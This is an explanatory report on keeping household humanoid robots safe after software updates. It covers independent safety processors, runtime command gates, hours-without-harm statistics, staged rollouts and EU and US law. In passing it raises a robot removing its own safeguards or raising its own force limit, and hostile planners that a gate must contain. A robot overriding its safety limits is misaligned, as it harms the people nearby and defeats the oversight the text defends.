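|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes, unless the robot can remove its own safeguards | Yes, if the network cannot change the limits | Yes, if the intruder cannot reach the safety processor |
| Inability | No | No, if a stronger model can use the link | No, because the intruder can do the planning |
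| Trustworthiness | Only after new tests | Only for the outside models tested | No, because the intruder can replace the model |

The bounded-risk argument relies on controls to limit harm from the robot's body, and on the robot's inability to cause almost any other kind of harm. A maker that wants its safety case to remain valid after software updates would need to rely on controls instead of inability for as many hazards as it can.

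### How an independent safety function works

A safety function is a part of the robot whose only job is to prevent harm. It is independent if it works even when the AI fails or gives a dangerous command. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe one that they built at Siemens around a Unitree G1, which was moving small cubes in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. It works in three steps:

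1. **Detection.** A light curtain, a row of beams across the open side of the area, detects a person within 11 milliseconds.
2. **Evaluation.** A separate safety controller checks the signal and sends a stop command by radio.
3. **Reaction.** The robot comes to a balanced standstill and stays there until a person resets it. It also stops if the radio link fails.

For an ordinary machine, engineers can calculate the reliability of all three steps from the known failure rates of the parts. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop that should fail dangerously about once in 136 million hours. In its last step, a pair of switches cuts the power. A walking humanoid would fall if its power were cut, so the G1's balancing software has to do the last step, and it runs on a computer that isn't built for safety functions. Ding and colleagues could measure how long this step takes but had no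 failure rate for it, and they do not claim that the whole system is certifiable.

Stopping a humanoid also takes time. If the command to stop arrives mid-step, the robot has to put its foot down before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, including up to a second for the robot's own movement. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed assumed in the relevant standard, covers about 1.8 metres in that time. In a narrow kitchen, the robot might have to begin stopping before the person comes through the door.

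A family can't put a light curtain around a robot that follows them through the house, so a home robot has to carry its safety function with it. That function would need:

- a processor with its own power and clock, so that a crashed planner cannot freeze it
- sensors that it reads directly, such as motor current, touch and distance, because a planner that overlooks a child would also leave the child out of its description of the room
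- limits on force and speed that the planner cannot change
- control over every path from the AI to the motors
- a safe state that the robot can reach from any position, such as kneeling, and with whatever it is holding.

If the robot receives a new task while carrying a hot drink, Tsai and colleagues want it to secure the drink first. They also point out that any safety mechanism needs enough information, time and control to act before harm occurs.

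*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives mathematical conditions under which a safety function holds for any AI model, even a hostile one. In its model, a gate checks each command before it reaches the motors. The AI must be unable to bypass the gate, and a trustworthy fallback must take over whenever the gate blocks a command. The gate must also have a reliable rule for all the commands it would allow, because checking them one at a time isn't enough.

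Suppose the gate wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous commands, and the planner tries another command whenever one is refused. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of *k* dangerous commands is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 commands and 92% for 50. This can happen without any malicious intent, since trying again after a refusal is normal. A force limit avoids this problem because a rule such as "never push harder than 140 newtons" covers every possible command.

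### Why it handles blows better than bleach

The safety processor needs only a few measurements to limit the force of a blow, such as the speed of the arm and the current in its motors, but it would have to identify what is in the toilet bowl to prevent the bleach accident.

Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any gate can do when its sensors give too little information. In the bleach example, α is the chance that the gate allows the robot to pour when the bowl contains ammonia, and β is the chance that it blocks the robot when the bowl contains only water. δ measures how well the sensors can tell the two bowls apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then:

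α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the toilet bowls look identical and the robot has only a camera, δ is 0. A gate that blocks just 5% of safe pours must then allow at least 95% of dangerous ones, however intelligent its software is. A gas sensor that raises δ to 0.9 lowers that minimum to 5%. A memory of which cleaner somebody used earlier would also help. Without such a sensor or memory, the gate can be safe only by refusing almost every pour, including the safe ones, which leaves the cleaning to the owner.

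Even with good sensors, the gate has to interpret what they detect. Tsai and colleagues describe 30 trials of a robot dog with a safety system that worked out rules from camera images and enforced them. The system reliably enforced correct boundaries, and the remaining failures came from misinterpreting the scene or misplacing a boundary. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a guard for a general-purpose robot may need an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's range of tasks. But such a guard would be another large AI model, and its maker would have to show that it was trustworthy too.

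Current guards are far from this. *EMBGuard* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model trained to detect household hazards. It scored 23.4% for identifying the hazard and recognised only 61.5% of safe cases as safe. The model may still prevent some accidents, but a robot maker could not give it a failure rate like that of an emergency stop.

Some contextual hazards become easier to address if the maker limits what the robot can physically do. A gripper too weak to open a child-resistant cap cannot pour bleach from a closed bottle, even if the planner misidentifies what is in the bowl. But the owner then has to open every such bottle herself.

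### What makers announced in 2026

In June NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, which it calls the industry's first full-stack safety system for robots. It runs on the IGX Thor, the industrial computer whose chip has a section set aside for safety. NVIDIA says this section has its own power, clocks and connections and is physically isolated from the main processors.

One part of Halos uses cameras mounted around a workplace. An AI system tracks people and vehicles, while a monitor checks for blocked lenses, poor light and lost connections. A simple program in the isolated section stops the machine, changes its speed or temporarily switches off some of its onboard safety functions. In NVIDIA's example, a forklift loading a trailer keeps stopping because its sensors register the trailer's walls as obstacles. The system switches off the forklift's own protection when the cameras show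 nobody nearby, and restores it if someone enters or the images get worse.

This may work well in a loading bay with a single entrance. In a home, a sofa could look empty when a child is asleep on it under a blanket, so switching off onboard protection because the room seems clear would be much riskier. The decision program is isolated, but it still relies on AI to detect people, and NVIDIA's announcement gives no figures for how often the AI misses someone.

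NVIDIA's description also leaves some doubt about how independent the safety function would be. Amit Goel, the company's senior director of robotics and edge-AI ecosystem, told the Wall Street Journal in the article republished by Mint that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often." Sharing information can prevent unnecessary stops, but if the safety software relies on the planner's information about the room, it can repeat the planner's mistakes.

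Agility is the first company to use parts of Halos, for robots in factories and warehouses. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory checks how a customer has integrated the system, but an outside body still has to certify the finished robot. The software was in early access when NVIDIA announced Halos, so it provides parts for a safety case but is not yet evidence that any home robot is safe.

### How many hours without harm are enough

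A maker can also collect evidence by counting the hours its robots work without seriously hurting anyone. If serious harm occurs at a steady rate of *p* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−pn), which is about 5% when *n* is 3/*p*. A maker that has seen no serious harm in 3/*p* hours can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*.

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot causes no more than one serious harm per million hours takes 3 million hours of operation without a serious harm. If 10,000 robots each work 4 hours a day, they complete 40,000 hours a day and reach that total in 75 days. If one serious harm occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 119 days.

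| Rate to rule out | Hours without serious harm | Time with 100 robots | Time with 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 75 days | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | About 21 years | 75 days |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | About 2,050 years | About 21 years |

One serious injury per million hours may not be good enough. A robot that works 4 hours a day for ten years runs for 14,600 hours, so at that rate its household would have about a 1.5% chance of a serious injury. Across 10,000 homes, that would be about 15 serious injuries a year. The families would also be the test subjects, and if the true rate were one per million hours, the robots would seriously injure an average of about three people during the 75 days of testing.

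The same arithmetic shows how little a short test can establish. Ding and colleagues cut the G1's connection 12 times, and each time the robot came to a balanced standstill. The true chance of a fall could still be as high as 22% per stop.

The hours also have to resemble the robot's later use. A million hours of folding towels are very little evidence that the robot is safe with knives, and hours in homes without children are little evidence that it is safe around toddlers. Logged hours don't measure the risk from intruders either, because an attacker chooses when to strike.

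### When an update makes earlier hours count for less

The calculation assumes that the software stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that each new version of a driverless car's software needs some testing on the road. For parts that use machine learning, it says data from earlier versions is probably unusable, because nobody can explain the models well enough to show that the new version will behave like the old one.

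If every update reset the count to zero, frequent updates would make some claims impossible to support. With a new version every 30 days, 10,000 robots would complete 1.2 million hours per version. Their maker could show at best that the rate was below 2.5 serious harms per million hours. It would need 25,000 robots to show a rate below one per million before the next update.

If the new version is probably no worse, throwing away all the earlier evidence seems wasteful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) propose a cautious way to keep some of it. They consider a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving, and assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Under that assumption, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones.

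If the same ratio applied to a robot update, 3 million hours with the old software would replace 360,000 hours with the new software and shorten the 75 days to 66. The saving might be smaller, because the value of old evidence levels off as more of it accumulates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also leave software changes to future work, and a retrained model can change less predictably than the weather.

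How much evidence an update invalidates depends on what it changes. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a new component that keeps to the agreed inputs and outputs may need only local checks, while a change in how components divide the work can invalidate several safety claims. For example, a new towel-folding skill leaves measurements of a separate force limiter valid, but a new balance controller invalidates the evidence about falls and every stop that depends on balance.

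An update can also weaken a safeguard without changing it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) explains that a new movement policy can put the robot in situations its failure detector was not set up for. A maker might then raise the detector's alarm threshold to reduce interruptions. Fewer alarms would make the robot look safer, even if it had become more dangerous.

### A procedure for updates

*Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) recommends that makers verify where an update came from and that nobody has altered it, check that it suits the hardware, test the affected safety functions, release it in stages and provide a way back where possible. A maker of home robots could begin by classifying each update according to what it might affect:

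| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Phone app or voice | That the change cannot affect movement |
| Better skill at an existing chore | Contextual hazards in that chore, failed dangerous attempts and older safety skills |
| New balance controller | Falls and stops, including in mid-step and with a load |
| New sensor software or alarm threshold | Every safety function that uses it |
| Higher speed or force limit, or a new tool | All contact hazards, as for a new robot |
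| New planner, on board or in the cloud | Harmful orders, adaptation when somebody blocks the robot, and cooperation between robots |

Testers should retest a robot's older skills after it learns a new one, because the learning can damage them. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) finds that no current humanoid system has a way of protecting safety-critical skills from other updates. A robot might learn to fold shirts faster and become worse at kneeling when a joint fails. The maker would find out only by testing the kneeling again.

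In a staged release, an update goes first to the maker's own robots, then to perhaps 100 homes whose owners have agreed, then to 1,000 and finally to all. Suppose a faulty update causes a serious injury every 1,000 hours of operation. In 10,000 homes, it would injure about 40 people on the first day. In 100 homes, the first injury would come after about two and a half days on average, and the maker could then stop the release. But two weeks without an injury in 100 homes provide only 5,600 hours of operation, enough to rule out a rate of about one injury per 1,900 hours. To detect rarer faults, the maker would also have to count near misses and interventions by remote operators. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that bases each stage on the confidence gained so far, so early releases expose few people.

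To allow rollback, the robot keeps the last approved version of its software on its drive and can return to it if the new one causes trouble. It should change versions only when it is sitting or docked, with nothing in its hands. The maker also has to block old versions with known security flaws, or an intruder could reinstall one. Even an old version without such flaws may no longer suit the robot if its joints have worn since that version last ran.

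The safest limits on a robot's speed and force are those set by its motors and gears, because software can't change them. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes wheeled robots for hospitals and factories, told the Journal that its robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. If a limit has to be a software setting, it should be in the safety processor, and ordinary updates should not be able to raise it. A technician could raise it with a physical key after the robot had passed the tests for the higher limit.

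The robot keeps a list of permitted outside controllers and refuses any model, app or operator that is not on it. Each entry names an exact version, not just a company, because a cloud provider can replace a model without sending anything to the robot. The entry also states which commands the controller may send and when its permission ends. Tsai and colleagues warn that an authorised command can still be physically unsafe, so commands from a permitted controller have to pass through the same safety functions as any others.

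Someone other than the maker should be able to check the result. *Safety Cases* recommends that auditors keep monitoring systems after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety argument. It also suggests that an independent team write a "risk case" setting out how the system could fail, so that evaluators do not rely only on the company selling it.

### Cost, and the delay to safety fixes

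Makers can object that all this is expensive and would delay updates that make robots safer. If a known fault causes one serious injury every 100,000 hours, 10,000 robots will injure someone about every two and a half days, so two weeks of staged testing would mean five or six more injuries. The burden is also heaviest for small companies. A maker with 500 robots would need about four years to complete 3 million hours.

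The maker can deal with the delay by handling restrictions separately from new abilities. On the day it discovers the fault, it can switch off the affected chore, lower a speed limit or remove an outside controller from the list. The permanent repair can then go through the stages while owners do without one chore. Even a restriction needs a quick test, because a lower limit on leg force, for example, could make the robot fall. If intruders are already using a security flaw, the maker may have to release the repair to every home at once and accept the risk that it is faulty.

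Independent safety functions can reduce the cost. If a force limiter meets the conditions set out by Wan and colleagues, the maker can replace the AI model as often as it likes without repeating the safety argument for blows. The maker pays for a separate processor and better sensors in each robot, but saves on testing at each update. The company with 500 robots also benefits, because it can support a claim about the limiter with the failure rates of its parts instead of years of use in homes.

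Each new planner still needs new tests with bleach, blueberries and blankets. A small company may be unable to afford enough of these tests, but it could sell a robot that does fewer chores.

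## What standards and laws ask of a household robot that changes after sale

A maker has to test its updates in stages, or keep a list of permitted outside controllers, only if a standard or a law requires it. A standard is a technical document that makers may choose to follow, while a law is binding. Either can cover the robot's body, its behaviour when it goes on sale, or what it could become after an update. Most existing rules cover the body and behaviour at the time of sale.

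### Standards for home robots

The main international standard is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026, when its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval.

The 2014 edition requires makers to keep the risk from wrong autonomous decisions acceptable, by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong one can do. In principle this includes learned behaviour, but the subject gets little space. ISO's 2024 draft of the replacement has about eight pages on hazards from the robot's movement, such as falls and collisions, and about one on "autonomous decisions and actions". Page counts are a crude measure, but the imbalance matches what engineers know how to test.

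The European version of the draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, so it may not apply to some humanoids. NEO's listed top running speed is 6.2 metres per second, or about 22 km/h, which puts it outside the standard already if the limit refers to what the motors allow. If the limit refers to what the software permits, an update that let NEO run at full speed would take it outside. The draft also excludes robots made before its publication date, so it would not apply to humanoids that people already own.

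ISO 13482 is voluntary, but if the European Union lists the new edition in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a robot that meets the standard also meets the matching requirements of European law.

ISO's draft standard for robots that must balance, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will not help families much because it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For household robots, it refers readers to ISO 13482. In July 2026 Mint reported that the ISO panel expected to publish a standard on loss of stability by mid-2028. Factory workers may therefore get a dedicated standard for robots that can topple before families do, although the new ISO 13482 also covers stability.

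The limits on contact force have the same drawback because they come from standards for industrial robots. The current edition of ISO 10218-1, the main standard for such robots, explicitly excludes consumer products (ISO, 2025). ISO has begun work on requirements common to industrial and service robots, but *Robotics — Safety requirements* is only a working draft. Sárosi found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

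UL 3300 is a US and Canadian standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It deals mainly with fire, electric shock and mechanical injury. It is voluntary, though a shop or an insurer can require it. A UL mark applies to the design the laboratory examined, so a maker that wants to keep the mark has to report changes that could affect safety. An update to the software that plans the robot's chores might not seem to count, because it doesn't alter the wiring, motors or protective circuits.

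### Is a household robot a machine or an appliance?

Europe's most detailed rules for robots are in the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It will replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027, according to the compliance website Cegate.

The Regulation excludes most "household appliances intended for domestic use" that European laws on electrical or radio equipment already cover, but it does not define "household appliances". The 2006 directive has a similar exclusion, and the European Commission's guide to it describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking. A humanoid advertised for laundry and tidying fits that description fairly well. But ISO's draft has an annex linking it to the Machinery Regulation, so its drafters evidently expect at least some service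 robots to count as machinery.

If a home robot with Wi-Fi is an appliance, it falls under the law on radio equipment, which includes a general duty to protect health and safety. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since December 13, 2024, covers risks that more specific laws leave out. It requires a safety assessment to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where these matter. This requirement comes closer to addressing updates than most product law does, but it is much less detailed than the Machinery Regulation.

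### What the Machinery Regulation requires

For most machines, the maker assesses safety itself and then attaches the CE mark, its declaration that the product meets European rules. Only a few categories require assessment by an outside body, including machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions.

A learned system that detects a child and stops the robot could therefore need an outside assessment, while the planner that decides to pour the bleach would not. This makes some sense, because people depend on a safety function when everything else has failed. But it also means a maker could connect its robots to the strongest AI model available without any outside body examining the model.

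The Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", according to the testing company Intertek (2025). The term could cover only systems that keep learning in the home, or it could also cover networks that the maker trained beforehand and then froze. Intertek says the meaning extends far beyond what many technologists would assume, which supports the broader reading. The preamble also lists opacity and dependence on data as reasons for the outside assessment, and both apply to frozen networks.

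Other requirements apply whoever does the assessment, and a two-legged robot would struggle with several of them:

- The robot must be stable enough not to fall over.
- A power cut or lost network connection must not create a dangerous situation, and the robot must not drop what it is holding.
- If its control system is self-evolving, the robot must not act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
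- Neither the robot nor its operator may change safety settings, even while the robot is learning, if the change could be dangerous.

A humanoid that collapses when its battery fails doesn't meet the requirement about power cuts. Legs aren't banned, though, because the European Union allows a maker to come as close to a requirement as the state of the art permits. An inspector could still ask why the maker didn't use wheels. The limit to a defined task is just as hard to apply to a robot sold to do any chore, because the maker could define the task as "housework", which excludes very little.

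The ban on changing safety settings is more useful, because it would prevent a learning robot from raising its own force limit. The robot must also record changes to its software. Its maker must be able to show authorities which versions of the safety software it has uploaded in the past five years. The Regulation does not require the same log for the planner, unless the planner is part of a safety function.

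### When an update counts as a substantial modification

Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the legal duties of its manufacturer and must assess the machine again. A change counts as substantial only if it meets four conditions:

1. Somebody makes it after the machine has gone on the market or into use, by physical or digital means.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
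3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. As a result, the machine needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or new measures to keep it stable or strong.

An update that the maker planned before selling the robot therefore doesn't count, however much it changes the robot's abilities. The maker has to consider planned updates in its original risk assessment. This could work well for a new towel-folding skill, but much less well for a planner that nobody has built yet. The Regulation doesn't specify how precisely a maker must describe a future update. A company might write "improved planning" in its 2027 assessment and treat a far more capable model in 2030 as foreseen. An authority could object that nobody can assess a model's hazards from those two words.

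The fourth condition suits a factory press better than a household robot that can misunderstand its surroundings. If an unplanned update lets a robot open bottles of bleach, and the robot then needs a gas sensor connected to its safety controls, the update probably counts as a substantial modification. Another unplanned update might make the robot more likely to hand a blueberry to an infant. No ordinary guard or sensor would help, so that update might not count even though the risk is greater. The preamble uses the broader phrase "new significant protective measures", but a preamble cannot override the definition in the law.

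Under an exemption, an owner who substantially modifies her robot for her own use does not become its manufacturer. This is reasonable for someone who adds a padded cover, but it also applies to someone who connects the robot to an unapproved cloud model, and nobody then has to assess the result.

The Regulation has a remedy for unsafe updates that fall outside the definition. If a maker has reason to believe a robot it sold does not meet the safety requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the robot. If the robot presents a risk, the maker must also inform the authorities. This duty can apply only once someone knows about the problem, which may be after an injury.

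### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI will apply to robots later than its drafters intended. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on July 24, 2026, postponed the duties for AI built into products until August 2, 2028, as KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The law also moved the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, a change that remained contentious until late in the negotiations.

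The Commission still has to write those requirements. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the Commission must adopt them in time to apply from August 2, 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, says the EU has not abandoned the requirements. Makers should be able to do one combined assessment instead of two. But a maker that sells a robot in early 2027 cannot yet know exactly what these rules will require of its AI.

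A robot that counts as an appliance with Wi-Fi would stay under the AI Act, which also treats AI in a product as high-risk mainly when it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment, so the planner might again not count as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified the Act's grace period for high-risk systems already on the market. The Act's duties generally apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly after the deadline, so a large update could bring an old robot under the new rules.

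The Cyber Resilience Act aims to protect connected products from intruders. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027, when makers will have to fix security flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Where technically possible, they will also have to deliver security fixes separately from new features, so an owner should not have to accept more capable planning software to get a security fix.

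A family might keep its robot for ten years, and the support period could end halfway through. The robot would still have a working body and a network connection, but the Act would no longer guarantee repairs. The Act also does not address whether the robot is safe when its authorised controller operates it.

### Who is liable in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals most directly with changes after sale. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

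Under the previous directive, from 1985, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale when deciding whether it is defective.

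Two identical robots sold a few weeks apart can therefore fall under different laws. If the maker put one on the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027, and the same faulty update causes each to injure someone, the person injured by the older robot may have a harder case.

### The United States

The product-liability lawyer writing on Mondaq claims "no coherent U.S. regulatory framework governs these devices". This is largely true of approval before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for most household products, does not approve robots, and no federal safety standard is specific to home humanoids. By law, the agency must generally rely on voluntary standards if they would adequately reduce the risk and most companies would follow them.

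The claim is less accurate about robots already in use. A company must tell the Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The Commission can seek a recall whether the defect was in the robot when it left the factory or arrived in an update. A recall may mean a repair, a replacement or a refund. The Commission usually negotiates recalls with companies and depends heavily on their reports.

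Injured people can also sue under state law. The lawyer describes three claims: that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that a particular robot had a manufacturing fault, or that the maker failed to warn customers. She considers failure to warn the easiest claim to make at present. For example, a company might not have told buyers that its robot cannot reliably distinguish a child from an adult.

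The lawyer doubts that courts can identify the "design" of a neural network that rewrites itself as it interacts with a home. This may overstate the difficulty, because when a maker trains a network in its own laboratory and then installs it, each version is a fixed design that experts can test. The experts need records showing which version was running when the injury happened, and the lawyer expects long disputes over access to them.

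| Rule | Body | Behaviour at sale | Updates after sale | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Yes | Yes | Only if the maker tests again | Voluntary |
| UL 3300 | Yes | Partly | Changes relevant to the certificate | Voluntary |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | Yes | Foreseen changes, and substantial modifications | From January 20, 2027, if the robot is machinery |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Yes, where other laws leave gaps | Yes, in the same gaps | Learning functions and unforeseen changes | Since December 13, 2024 |
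| AI Act | No | Mainly AI in safety functions | Significant design changes | From August 2, 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Security only | Security fixes during the support period | Partly since September 11, 2026; fully from December 11, 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the maker controls them | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| US consumer product safety law | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually after a hazard appears | Now |

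### One update in Munich and Ohio

Suppose a maker sells identical 60 kg humanoid robots to a family in Munich and a family in Ohio in February 2027. In June it replaces the robots' modest planner with a link to a much stronger cloud model. The robots can now find another route when someone shuts a door, and they can work out how to open bottles they couldn't open before. In July, in each home, the robot pours bleach into a toilet bowl containing an ammonia cleaner, and the gas injures a grandmother.

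**Who must assess the update in Munich?** If the robot is machinery and the maker planned the update before the sale, the original risk assessment should already have covered it, and the maker does not have to repeat the formal assessment. An unplanned update needs a new assessment only if it meets the other conditions for a substantial modification, and the need for a gas sensor might meet them. The maker would normally do this assessment itself, because the planner is not a safety function. If the robot is an appliance, the maker also does most of the checking, under the more general rules.

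If another company supplied the planner and the change was substantial, that company would take over the manufacturer's duties for the modified robot. Nobody would have to reassess the robot if the family had connected the model themselves.

The robot is new enough to be covered by the Product Liability Directive, so the grandmother in Munich can claim compensation from the maker under the German law that implements it. She has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The company that provides the cloud model may also be liable if the maker built that company's service into the robot.

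The maker could argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That argument would be difficult to make here, since researchers had already published the example of a robot mixing bleach and ammonia. If the family had connected an unapproved model, the maker would have a much better defence. The grandmother might then have to sue a software company she had never heard of, or her own relatives under ordinary negligence law.

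For the robot in Ohio, no federal agency has to approve the update, and the maker has no general legal duty to have an outside laboratory test it. If the robot has a UL mark, the maker may have to submit the change to UL to keep the mark. After the injury, the maker would probably have to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which could press the maker to remove the cloud planner from every robot it had sold.

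The grandmother's claim against the maker is less certain under Ohio law. The state's product liability statute defines a product as tangible property and judges its design by the risks and benefits at the time the product left the manufacturer's control. The maker could argue that the robot was safe in February and that a model in a data centre is not tangible property. She could reply that the robot was badly designed from the start because it could receive such an update without any check on the chemicals it pours. She could also argue that the maker should have warned owners when it changed the planner.

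Insurance might not cover injuries caused by such a robot. A lawyer writing on Mondaq warns that a maker's liability policy may not have been written for a product that keeps changing after sale, and that most cyber policies explicitly exclude bodily injury. A homeowner's policy might pay if the robot injures a visitor, but if it injures a grandmother, coverage could depend on whether she lives in the house.
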